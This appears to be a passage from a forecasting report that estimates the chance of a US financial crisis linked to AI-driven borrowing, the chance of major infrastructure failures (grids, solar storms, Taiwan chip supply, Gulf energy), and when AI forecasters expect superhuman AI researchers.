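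News reports also disagree about what the Fed's $3 trillion includes. CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) counts debt as part of it, as does iAfrica. Barr's speech leaves debt out, and so does the total that Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt from the seven companies' filings:

- $1.14 trillion of leases that have not started;
- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts;
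- $115 billion of guarantees for other companies.

These total about $3.18 trillion without any ordinary debt, so Barr's version is almost certainly right. Reports also differ on when the companies' ordinary debt would pass $800 billion. Barr expected this by the end of 2026, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already happened by the middle of the year.

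The $3 trillion is a maximum, and much of it is for things the companies expect to need. It counts payments due over many years at face value, although $1 billion due in 2040 is a much lighter burden than $1 billion due next month. Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts includes content, so some of the total is unrelated to data centres. Guarantees for other companies make up only about 4% of the total, or about 7% with Nvidia's August guarantee. The Fed warns that the figures are "not directly comparable" with debt.

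Still, the Fed has good reason to count these commitments. If demand falls, companies can't cancel signed contracts as easily as they can cancel plans. Suppliers and developers have also relied on those contracts to borrow, so a large company that tried to renegotiate could cause losses elsewhere.

The Fed also asked 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system. Twenty of them (87%) named AI, compared with half of those asked in the spring. Twelve (52%) named a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, up from 35%, according to Mint (2026). The Fed held the survey in September and October, before the worst day of the sell-off. The answers show what a small group of professionals worried about, but not how likely they thought a crisis was.

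### Dot-com or subprime

In its review, the ECB wrote that the rapid shift to debt brings to mind both the dot-com bubble and the boom in subprime mortgages (home loans to Americans with poor credit). Shareholders bore most of the losses from the dot-com bubble, while the subprime boom helped cause the 2008 banking crisis. A forecaster therefore needs to know which one the AI boom resembles more.

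Some of the AI boom's financing resembles subprime lending. Companies owe money that their balance sheets do not show, loans last longer than the assets they paid for, and investors have built up debt outside the banks. Investors also seem to doubt hyperscalers' credit ratings. They have begun to demand more interest from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same rating, especially on long-term bonds. In December 2007, Citigroup had to take back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had set up outside its balance sheet. The ECB thinks AI companies could also have to bring hidden debts onto their balance sheets, though gradually.

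However, Citigroup was a bank, and when a bank takes back bad assets it may have to stop lending. A hyperscaler in the same position would more likely cut its spending on data centres. That would hurt suppliers and could slow the economy, but it would not directly cut off credit to households and other firms.

The AI boom resembles the dot-com boom in the share market and in construction. Initial public offerings in the United States are on course to raise more in 2026, relative to the size of the economy, than they did at the dot-com peak. ECB staff estimate the 2026 total at about $212 billion, compared with $44 billion in 2025. The Fed compares data-centre construction with the telecoms boom of the dot-com years and thinks AI investment may soon exceed it.

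So far, the AI boom looks more like the dot-com boom than like subprime, but that comparison becomes less reassuring with each year that companies borrow hundreds of billions more for data centres.

### Who would bear the losses

The Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion for the largest American banks covers large technology companies, data-centre developers, the separate legal entities that own AI projects, private credit funds and electricity companies. Most of these borrowers could probably keep up their payments even if AI shares halved. If the banks lost a tenth of the total, they would lose about $100 billion, spread across many institutions.

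High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of developers' debt. This protects banks from the first losses but makes it harder to tell who would bear them. Barr warned that such uncertainty can make a sell-off worse.

He was less concerned about direct losses on AI debt, which he called "still-limited", than about investors who buy shares with borrowed money. For example, a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund, might own $100 million of shares, bought with $75 million of borrowed money and $25 million of its own. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $90 million and the fund has only $15 million of its own money left. To return to its original ratio of $4 of shares for each $1 of its own money, it has to sell $30 million of shares. If many funds do this at once, their sales push prices down further and force more sales. The large banks that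 lend to hedge funds could then lose money even if every data-centre developer were still repaying its debts.

The European Central Bank (ECB) reaches a similar view of Europe. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vujčić says banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links to other financial firms. The ECB is more worried about these firms than about banks. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) notes that the ECB considers the firms' safeguards "less developed".

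### The sell-off since October

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, reached a record on 6 October 2026. By the close on 4 November it had fallen about 7%. The Fed's report, which uses data up to 28 October, says enthusiasm for AI was still supporting share prices, but concern about companies' spending and borrowing plans was holding them back. Yields on American government debt had also risen markedly since the spring, which makes long-term projects more expensive to finance.

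The largest fall came on Thursday 5 November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links it to the midterm elections earlier that week, in which voters backed limits on data centres. The Nasdaq fell 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its October record. The S&P 500, which tracks large American companies across industries, fell 4.4%, its worst day since the tariff announcements of April 2025.

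| Company | Fall on 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced Micro Devices (chips) | 17.3% |
| CoreWeave (rents out AI computing) | 9.8% |
| Nvidia (chips) | 9.3% |
| GE Vernova (power equipment) | 7.5% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet | between 2% and 4% each |

Shares in companies that sell to data centres fell much further than shares in the four hyperscalers. This makes sense if investors expected limits on construction, since a hyperscaler that builds less also saves money.

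The VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, rose more than 65% in one day, to 27.45. The economic news that day was fairly good. Fewer Americans had applied for unemployment benefits, and productivity had grown faster than economists expected. The yield on ten-year government debt fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, which suggests some investors moved money into safer assets.

Nvidia had more bad news on 12 November, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. The Fed had already finished collecting data for its report, so the report could not cover his resignation.

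In the bond market, AI borrowers have had more trouble than other companies. In late October, the extra interest that companies pay over government debt was still below its long-run median. It had barely changed for companies with good credit ratings and had risen slightly for riskier ones. Barr said on 16 November that the cost of capital had risen significantly for the weaker AI companies that depend most on outside money. iAfrica reported that after the sell-off some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and some companies shelved bond sales. When the ECB published its review on 18 November, these problems had not become a general shortage of credit.

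### Which thresholds have been met

By 5 November the Nasdaq was in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its last peak. Stanciuc reports a correction only for that index. The S&P 500, usually treated as the main American share index, closed at 7,353.73 that day, so it would qualify only if its last peak was about 8,171 or higher.

The evidence to mid-November does not point to a recession. The figures on jobs and productivity were encouraging. The National Bureau of Economic Research has not declared a recession, but that means little by itself because it usually takes months to do so. Barr said a larger fall could cause a recession because companies would invest less, which lowers output directly, and people who had lost wealth would spend less. AI investment has been a major source of American growth in 2026, so the effect of lower investment could be large. The Bank of England's July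 2026 scenario for an AI downturn has UK output falling by up to 2.2%, which could easily be a recession without being a financial crisis.

There has been no financial crisis. In mid-November, the ECB still judged euro-area banks strong enough to absorb shocks, and American companies had been borrowing at a record pace to fund AI.

The sell-off is therefore not yet a shock. It could become one if lenders' reluctance lasts long enough for developers to abandon projects.

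### Whether the United States is in the red zone

The United States easily meets the share-price condition for the business red zone, which is an inflation-adjusted rise of about 30% over three years. The S&P 500 was at around 4,400 in early November 2023, so it was still up by about two-thirds after the fall of 5 November.

It does not meet the debt condition. According to the Fed's report, business debt has continued to fall slowly relative to GDP, though it remains in the top quarter of its historical range. AI companies have borrowed heavily, but not enough to raise the overall ratio.

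Households do not meet the test either, so the warning sign that preceded the American crisis of 2007 is absent. Their debt has also been falling relative to GDP and is below its historical median, and house prices are rising only slowly.

The result for businesses is less certain, because the test counts only recorded debt. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so the debt cutoff of about 9% of GDP is about $2.8 trillion. The $3 trillion of company commitments in the Fed's figures would slightly exceed that if they all counted as debt and had all appeared within three years. But most of them are orders for goods and services that the companies have not yet received. The leases alone come to less than 4% of GDP, and some developers' loans against those leases are already in the debt figures. Even on a cautious reading of the unrecorded commitments, the United States is below the cutoff.

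It could reach that point within a few years. If companies kept borrowing for AI at the pace of early to late 2026, they would issue new debt worth 7% or 8% of GDP over three years. Repayments and slower borrowing by other companies would offset part of this. If share prices fell heavily in the meantime, the country would no longer meet the share-price half of the test, but lenders would still hold the loans.

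### Reasons to doubt that a crisis is close

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, does not regard the boom as a bubble. In an interview published in August in The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026), he said that companies with high earnings were managing the extra borrowing and that the debt did not worry him much at the time. The same article quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who calculated that data-centre construction was still less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP.

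Both men spoke before the sell-off, and the high earnings Williams relied on no longer cover most hyperscalers' investment. His argument still holds for the largest companies, which could cut construction and use their earnings to repay debt. It is weaker for the smaller firms that rent chips or develop data centres, because they have no other business to support them.

Expected earnings have also risen faster than share prices, which lowered the ratio of American share prices to expected earnings over the year before the Fed's report, though the ratio remained above its historical median. But some of those expected earnings come from circular deals, and the ECB thinks cheaper AI models could disappoint investors who expect today's leaders to stay ahead. Rising sales are only limited reassurance, because they did not help to predict which American industries would crash after earlier booms.

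The condition of banks is the strongest reason to expect losses without a crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of its May 2026 report, reports that banks' capital has risen relative to their assets and that losses on the bonds they hold have shrunk. In the euro area, 2.2% of bank loans were in trouble in September, a record low. Low rates of bad loans are normal late in a boom, so they are weak evidence of how borrowers will cope in a downturn. Capital is better evidence because it can absorb losses from any source.

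Investors can lose money even if AI succeeds. Barr pointed out that AI could greatly improve productivity and still earn its investors less, or later, than they expected. Rapid technical progress is therefore weak evidence that the financing is safe.

### A crisis rate for present conditions

A crisis followed within three years in 11% of the post-war cases in which share prices rose steeply but business debt grew at a middling pace. These conditions are the closest match to the United States in November 2026, although American business debt has been falling relative to GDP. An 11% chance over three years converts to a hazard rate of −ln(1 − 0.11) / 3, or about 3.9% a year.

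The official debt figures may be missing something, so a forecaster should also give some weight to the business red zone, where a crisis followed in 45% of cases. With a one-in-ten chance that the United States really belongs there, the calculation is:

0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 45% = 14.4% over three years, or about 5.2% a year.

A one-in-four chance gives 19.5% over three years, or about 7.2% a year. The lower weight seems more reasonable because most of the hidden commitments are not debt and the recorded ratio is falling.

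Other considerations point to a lower rate. Historians' lists include crises too small to affect a fifth of all lending, and American banks have more capital than most banks in the historical sample did. On the other hand, a crisis could start outside AI. The ECB is also worried about high government debt, which could itself cause losses and leave governments with less money for a rescue.

A reasonable estimate of the chance of a financial crisis in the United States is 3% to 7% a year over the next three years, with about 5% as a working figure. At 5% a year, the chance of a crisis by late 2029 is roughly 14%. Another large fall in AI shares and a recession are each much more likely than that.

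## Estimating the chance of a large infrastructure failure

A financial crisis in the United States has perhaps a 5% chance of starting in a given year. Forecasters have far fewer past cases of large infrastructure failure to count. Grids fail often but usually recover within days, and no war or earthquake has yet stopped the world's supply of advanced chips for months. An estimate therefore has to draw on how each kind of failure spreads and on published forecasts, which can differ by a factor of about 17.

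A power grid failure, a solar storm, or a disruption to Taiwan's chip factories or to fuel supplies from the Persian Gulf could cause a shock without any AI system misbehaving. AI-assisted cyberattacks would add to the risk.

### Electricity grids

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second and keep its voltage within narrow limits. When the voltage gets too high or too low, power plants disconnect automatically to protect their equipment. Each disconnection can move the voltage further from normal and cause more plants to disconnect.

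Spain and Portugal lost power this way on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, sets out the sequence:

1. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts (MW) of generation near Granada disconnected. It had been helping to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose.
2. Within twenty seconds, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz and 928 MW across five provinces.
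3. The voltage kept rising and more plants disconnected. At 12:33:19 the two countries fell out of step with the rest of the European grid.
4. Two seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but they could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

The first three losses came to about 2,000 MW, or 8% of the 25,638 MW that Spain was using, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Operators restored power after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

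The investigators found several causes. Many wind and solar plants could not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants did not control voltage as the rules required. Operators also had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and had connected only about 58% of it when the failure began. Existing technology can fix these problems, so Spain's future risk may be lower than its past risk.

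ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes that day's blackout as the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years. One such event in about 20 years suggests a rate of roughly 5% a year for Europe as a whole, but a single case is weak evidence, and this one lasted less than a day.

Storms cause longer outages more often. Two days after Hurricane Beryl struck Texas in July 2024, more than a million homes and businesses around Houston still had no electricity. Outages that last for months are much rarer. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, much of Puerto Rico went without power for months, but the island had about 3.3 million people, well below the ten million this report requires to count an event as a loss of essential supply.

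The length of an outage depends mostly on how much equipment the failure destroys. Operators can restart an undamaged grid within hours or days. If many large transformers burn out, repairs take much longer, because manufacturers often need more than a year to deliver replacements.

### Data centres and the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, expects data centres to cause most of the growth in electricity demand over the next decade. According to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*, NERC projected in its January 2026 assessment that peak demand will rise by 224 gigawatts (GW) in summer and 245 GW in winter by 2035. A year earlier, it had projected increases of 132 GW and 149 GW.

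One measure of the resulting strain is the reserve margin, the percentage by which available supply exceeds expected peak demand. Kearney and McLaughlin, in *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand*, report that NERC expects the margin to fall by 2030 from nearly 30% to about 14% in PJM, the largest American regional grid, and from 11% to 4% in MISO, which serves much of the Midwest.

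NERC leaves out speculative data-centre projects, but its figures date from mid-2025, before investors began selling AI shares and debt. If companies now cancel projects, demand will grow more slowly and the margins will shrink less. John Moura, who directs NERC's assessments, said they show a "risk trajectory" rather than certainties.

The short-term assessments are less worrying. NERC found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, although analysts called this a reprieve and not a fix, as Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*. The supply outlook for the winter of 2026–27 has improved. The main concern is that power lines and gas pipelines could limit supply during extreme weather in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England, according to Walton (2026) in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource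 improvements*. Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that demand is rising in 21 of the 23 regions NERC assessed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission similarly found that the country has more generation than last winter, but that data centres have reduced the margin for error (The Times Leader, *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold*, 2026).

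When supply runs short, operators usually cut off groups of customers for a few hours at a time. Thinner supply margins therefore make short outages more likely but have much less effect on the chance of losing power for months, unless a shortage gets out of control. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants and gas equipment across Texas, and the grid operator said afterwards that the system had been minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks or longer.

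Data centres can also destabilise a grid by disconnecting suddenly. When voltage dips, many switch to backup power at the same moment, and the fall in demand pushes the voltage up, as in Spain. About 1,500 MW of data centres in northern Virginia did this in July 2024. NERC has since issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, which requires companies to address the problem (Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*). In a shortage, Skinner reports, grid operators can seek emergency authority as a last resort to make data centres use their backup generators, which leaves more electricity for everyone else.

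### Solar storms

A solar storm begins when the sun throws out a cloud of charged, magnetised gas. If the cloud reaches Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, which creates electric fields in the ground. These fields drive extra currents through long power lines, and the currents can trip safety systems or overheat transformers.

The Dst index, the standard measure of a geomagnetic storm's strength, records how far the magnetic field near the equator weakens, in nanotesla (nT). The strongest storm since continuous records began in 1957 reached 589 nT in March 1989 and cut power to six million people in Quebec for less than a day. The Carrington event of 1859, the largest storm known, probably reached about 850 nT.

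In 2012, Peter Riley published the most widely quoted estimate of the chance of another Carrington event. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, gave two estimates based on different assumptions about how rare strong storms are. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019) and David Roodman's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, written for Open Philanthropy, give much lower figures. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts*, a study of British power lines, cites an estimate by Kataoka that uses sunspot numbers. *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles* (2020) uses a cruder magnetic record dating from 1868 and estimates that a storm of about 809 nT occurs once in 151 years.

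| Estimate | Chance per decade | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | none given |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% | 0.9% to 18.7% |
| Record since 1868 | about 6%, converted from once in 151 years | none per decade |
| Kataoka | 4% to 6% | none given |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6% to 9.0% |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.9% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Open Philanthropy | 0.7% | 0% to 11.6% |

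Much of the disagreement is about storms stronger than any since 1957. Researchers fit a curve to the recorded storms and extend it to 850 nT, so their estimates depend on the curve's shape. With a power law, each doubling in strength makes storms rarer by the same factor. The curve that Moriña and colleagues used falls much faster. They estimate that storms of 800 nT are about 120 times rarer than storms of 400 nT, and that storms of 1,600 nT are about 7,000 times rarer than storms of 800 nT. They found that this curve fitted the strongest storms better than a power law, and Roodman reached a similar conclusion.

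Moriña and colleagues also dropped the usual assumption that the hazard rate is constant, because the storms since 1957 come in clusters. In their model, the hazard falls as time passes without a storm. The chance of a Carrington event in the next *d* years, after *t* years without one, is:

*P* = 1 − exp[(*t*/τ)^γ − ((*t* + *d*)/τ)^γ]

τ sets the typical wait between storms, and γ sets how strongly they cluster, where γ = 1 gives a constant rate. The estimates for a storm of 850 nT were τ = 1,544 years and γ = 0.68. In 2018, 159 years had passed since 1859, so the two terms were about 0.213 and 0.222, and the chance of such a storm over the next ten years was about 0.9%.

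Researchers also disagree about the strength of the 1859 storm. An early estimate put it at 1,760 nT. If that was right, Moriña and colleagues' estimate of the chance of a repeat would drop to 0.0005% per decade, compared with 1.5% from Riley's method. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) argues that storms cannot get much stronger than about 851 nT, so the lower estimate for 1859 would be the worst case.

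Finally, the record is too short to firmly rule out either Roodman's best guess or Riley's, though the two are far apart. Roodman tested several statistical methods on millions of artificial data sets and found that most gave ranges that were too narrow. From the actual record, the most reliable method gave a range of 0% to 11.6%, which almost reaches Riley's 12%. A middle figure of 3% per decade, or 0.3% a year, is reasonable.

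### What a Carrington event would damage

Estimates of the damage have varied as much as estimates of the frequency. In 2013, the Lloyd's insurance market said such a storm could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for several weeks to two years (Insurance Journal, *Lloyd’s Report Highlights Solar Storm Threat as Emerging Risk*, 2013). In a 2026 model by Oughton and colleagues, which the science magazine Eos summarised in September, a once-in-250-years storm would cut power to up to 5 million Americans and cost $1.81 billion a day. The researchers checked the model against measurements from a 2024 storm, but it does not cover failures that cascade through the grid, as in Spain, so the true number could be higher.

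Other recent work also points to outages shorter than two years. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025) expects blackouts of days or weeks in a worst case, mainly in the Midwest and the East, where the bedrock exposes the grid to stronger electric fields. A British government research council found in January 2026 that a storm of a size expected every 100 to 200 years could cause regional outages and age transformers prematurely, which would reduce the grid's capacity for months or years (French, 2026, *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*). But researchers may have underestimated how strongly Earth's magnetic field responds to intense storms (University of Alaska Fairbanks, 2026, *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought*).

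A strong solar storm in November 2025 caused a 30-minute radio blackout and delayed a satellite launch, but it was far too weak to settle the argument.

If a Carrington event had a one-in-three chance of leaving ten million people short of electricity for 90 days, the yearly rate of such a loss would be 0.3% × 1/3, or about 0.1%. The one-in-three figure is a guess, and it is high if Oughton and colleagues are right.

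### Chips from Taiwan

One company, TSMC, makes most of Taiwan's advanced chips. An invasion, a blockade or an earthquake could interrupt supply, but for very different lengths of time.

An invasion of Taiwan could stop chip production even if no missile hit a factory, because the factories need constant electricity, imported chemicals and foreign engineers to maintain their machines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that even without a wider war, the sanctions imposed in response to an invasion would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. Recovery could take years. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output.

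Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that war derails transformative AI by 2043 at 30%, with Taiwan as their main example. Over 20 years, that converts to a hazard rate of about 1.8% a year. This is probably too high as an estimate of the risk to chip supply, because it includes other wars, such as an attack by Russia, and because they assume that AI is already well on the way to being transformative, which they think would make war more likely. However, it leaves out wars that would interrupt chip deliveries for a year without delaying AI past 2043.

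A blockade would work more slowly. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its gas tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. Without new deliveries, the government would soon have to choose between supplying factories and supplying homes. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a blockade at about 5% of world output, half that of a war. The probability is hard to estimate because a blockade could mean inspecting a few ships, stopping all of them, or starting with inspections and escalating. China has practised surrounding the island in several large exercises since August 2022.

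Earthquakes are far more common than either, but they have done modest damage so far. Shaking ruins chips in production and knocks precise machines out of alignment. After the magnitude 7.4 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours. The deadlier earthquake of 1999 interrupted production for longer, mainly because factories lost power, but most were running again within weeks. Neither earthquake came close to halving world deliveries for 90 days, but a strong one directly beneath a cluster of factories could do much more damage.

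For all three together, a rate of 0.5% to 2% a year seems reasonable, with 1% as a working figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from war and blockade. The estimate is a judgement about what the Chinese and American governments will do, and we can do little to test it against past events.

### Oil and gas from the Gulf

The most serious current disruption is in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. About 138 ships a day passed through it in 2025. The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026, and from 22 to 25 November the US Navy assisted only about 32 crossings a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). A few other ships cross unassisted. There were more than 30 attacks on shipping in October, the most in any month of the war (Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise*).

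Oil exports have fallen much less than shipping. HeadTopics' *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Disruptions and Iran's Naval Tactics* reports that the main Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day in November, about 80% of the pre-war level. About a third went by pipeline to ports outside the strait. Tankers carried the rest through the strait, often transferring it to other ships in safer water. Oil prices were about 30% higher than before the war, which led households and firms to use less. These arrangements may not last. Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site, relays a *Financial Times* report that oil shipments through the strait nearly halved between the first and second weeks of November.

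Liquefied natural gas has been harder to reroute, because Qatar has no pipeline to carry its exports around the strait. About a fifth of the world's liquefied gas trade passed through Hormuz in 2024, nearly all of it from Qatar (BIC Magazine's *About one-fifth of global liquefied natural gas trade*). Qatar loaded about 2.7 million tonnes in October 2026, compared with exports of 6.2 million in February, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika. If other suppliers' exports were unchanged, the shortfall would be about a tenth of world trade. October was Qatar's best month since the war began, so the loss was larger earlier in the war.

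Chipmakers are exposed to this loss. Before the war, 83% of the liquefied gas that passed through Hormuz went to Asia, where most advanced chips are made. South Korea, the leading producer of memory chips, was among the three largest buyers, and Taiwan bought roughly a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar. Qatar's gas also yields close to a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers.

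The shipping and export figures show exposure, but not whether any chip factory or data centre had to cut back. American data centres have some protection because the United States produces its own gas. AI companies were still borrowing at a record pace in the autumn, so any effect on them was too small to stop the investment boom. The risk could grow if the war continues. In November, the European Central Bank warned that prolonged disruption to energy supplies could test the euro area's resilience, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

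Historians of the oil market usually count five earlier disruptions of this size in the Middle East since 1950 (1956, 1973, 1978, 1980 and 1990). Including 2026, that makes six in 77 years, or about 8% a year. None of the first five cut world oil supply by more than about a tenth. They mainly affected prices, and several helped cause recessions. The 1973 oil embargo also changed energy policy for decades, so it was a shock even though most people could still buy fuel.

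The threshold for a loss of essential supply is much higher. The fall in Gulf exports does not show that any large population has gone 90 days on less than half its normal fuel or electricity, although poor countries with little storage are the most likely to do so. A rough guess is 0.3% a year, or one such loss for about every 25 disruptions.

### Why averages fail for rare events

A simple average works for market corrections because there are dozens of them. For something that happens once a century, the record may contain no cases. If an event has a 1% chance each year, there is a 55% chance that it will not happen in 60 years, and a simple average would then estimate its rate as zero. A record with no events in 60 years is consistent with any yearly chance from zero to almost 5%.

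Average losses mislead in a similar way. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's estimates that a major solar storm would cost the world economy $2.4 trillion over five years, with a range from $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion. It multiplies the $2.4 trillion by the chance of a storm and gets an expected loss of $17 billion. But the storm will either not happen or cost far more than that, so a government that set aside $17 billion would have either more than it needed or far too little.

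Dividing the two figures gives the chance that Lloyd's used, about 0.7%. This matches a storm every 140 years or so if it is a chance per year, but Roodman's much lower estimate if it is a chance per decade, so leaving out the period can easily make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

### How separate risks add up

The chance that at least one of several unlikely events happens can be fairly high. If the events are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each, and subtracting it from 100% gives the chance of at least one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give transformative AI a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war before 2043, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe depressions. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one. Adding the three risks would give 45%, which is too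 high because it counts cases with multiple events more than once.

Hazard rates are simpler because a forecaster can add the rates of independent events and convert the total to a probability.

The wording of a risk can greatly change the estimate. "Five once-a-century disasters" could mean that each of the five has a yearly rate of 1%, or that one of the five happens about once a century.

| Meaning | Total yearly rate | At least one in 20 years | At least one in 100 years |
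|---|---|---|---|
| The five share a rate of 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| Each of the five has a rate of 1% | 5% | 63% | 99% |

The 63% appears twice because 20 years at 5% a year carries the same risk as 100 years at 1% a year. It also means that a once-a-century event has a 37% chance of not happening in a given century.

Applied to a loss of essential supply lasting months, the method gives:

| Source of the loss | Working rate per year | Plausible range |
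|---|---|---|
| Grid failure from weather or faults | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Solar storm | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Chips from Taiwan | 1% | 0.5% to 2% |
| Fuel from the Gulf | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Total | 1.5% | 0.6% to 3% |

The grid figure is a judgement based on the lack of any such case in modern Europe or North America. At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one loss is about 14% in ten years and 26% in twenty. Taiwan accounts for two-thirds of the total, so better estimates for solar storms would hardly change the total.

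The four risks are partly linked. A war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on power grids, and a long closure of Hormuz would leave Taiwan with less gas if a blockade began. These links make failures more likely to happen together. If the individual rates are right, this slightly lowers the chance of at least one failure but raises the chance that governments will have to deal with two at once.

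## Calculating which is likely to come first

If the United States has about a 5% chance of a financial crisis each year, the next crisis would probably come after an AI milestone reached in 2027 but before one reached in 2050. Forecasters have defended both dates this year, partly because they are forecasting different milestones.

### When forecasters expect AI

The most recent forecast also gives the earliest date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project and dated 10 November, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody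 deliberately slows AI development by much.

| Forecast | What it dates | Latest median | Earlier median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | About 2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The stronger version of "general AI" | October 2032 | April 2033 (February 2026) |
| Survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | 2047 (2023) |
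| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of its panel agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 2050 | None |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a strong professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The experts' date assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, an outcome to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%.

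The institute's panel has become more confident that AI will matter, judging by its published results on a different question. Among experts who answered both the first and eighth surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

The median forecast in the survey of AI researchers has moved further, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The latest median for the automation of every occupation was 2098. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, published these results in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its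 sample.

Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. However, every method has serious limitations, and few such forecasts have reached their target dates.

### How far to trust the 2027 date

The November update relies heavily on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, and its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

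Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the project's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
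| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent, because several use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Test scores, another main source, cover only tasks that are easy to measure.

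In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

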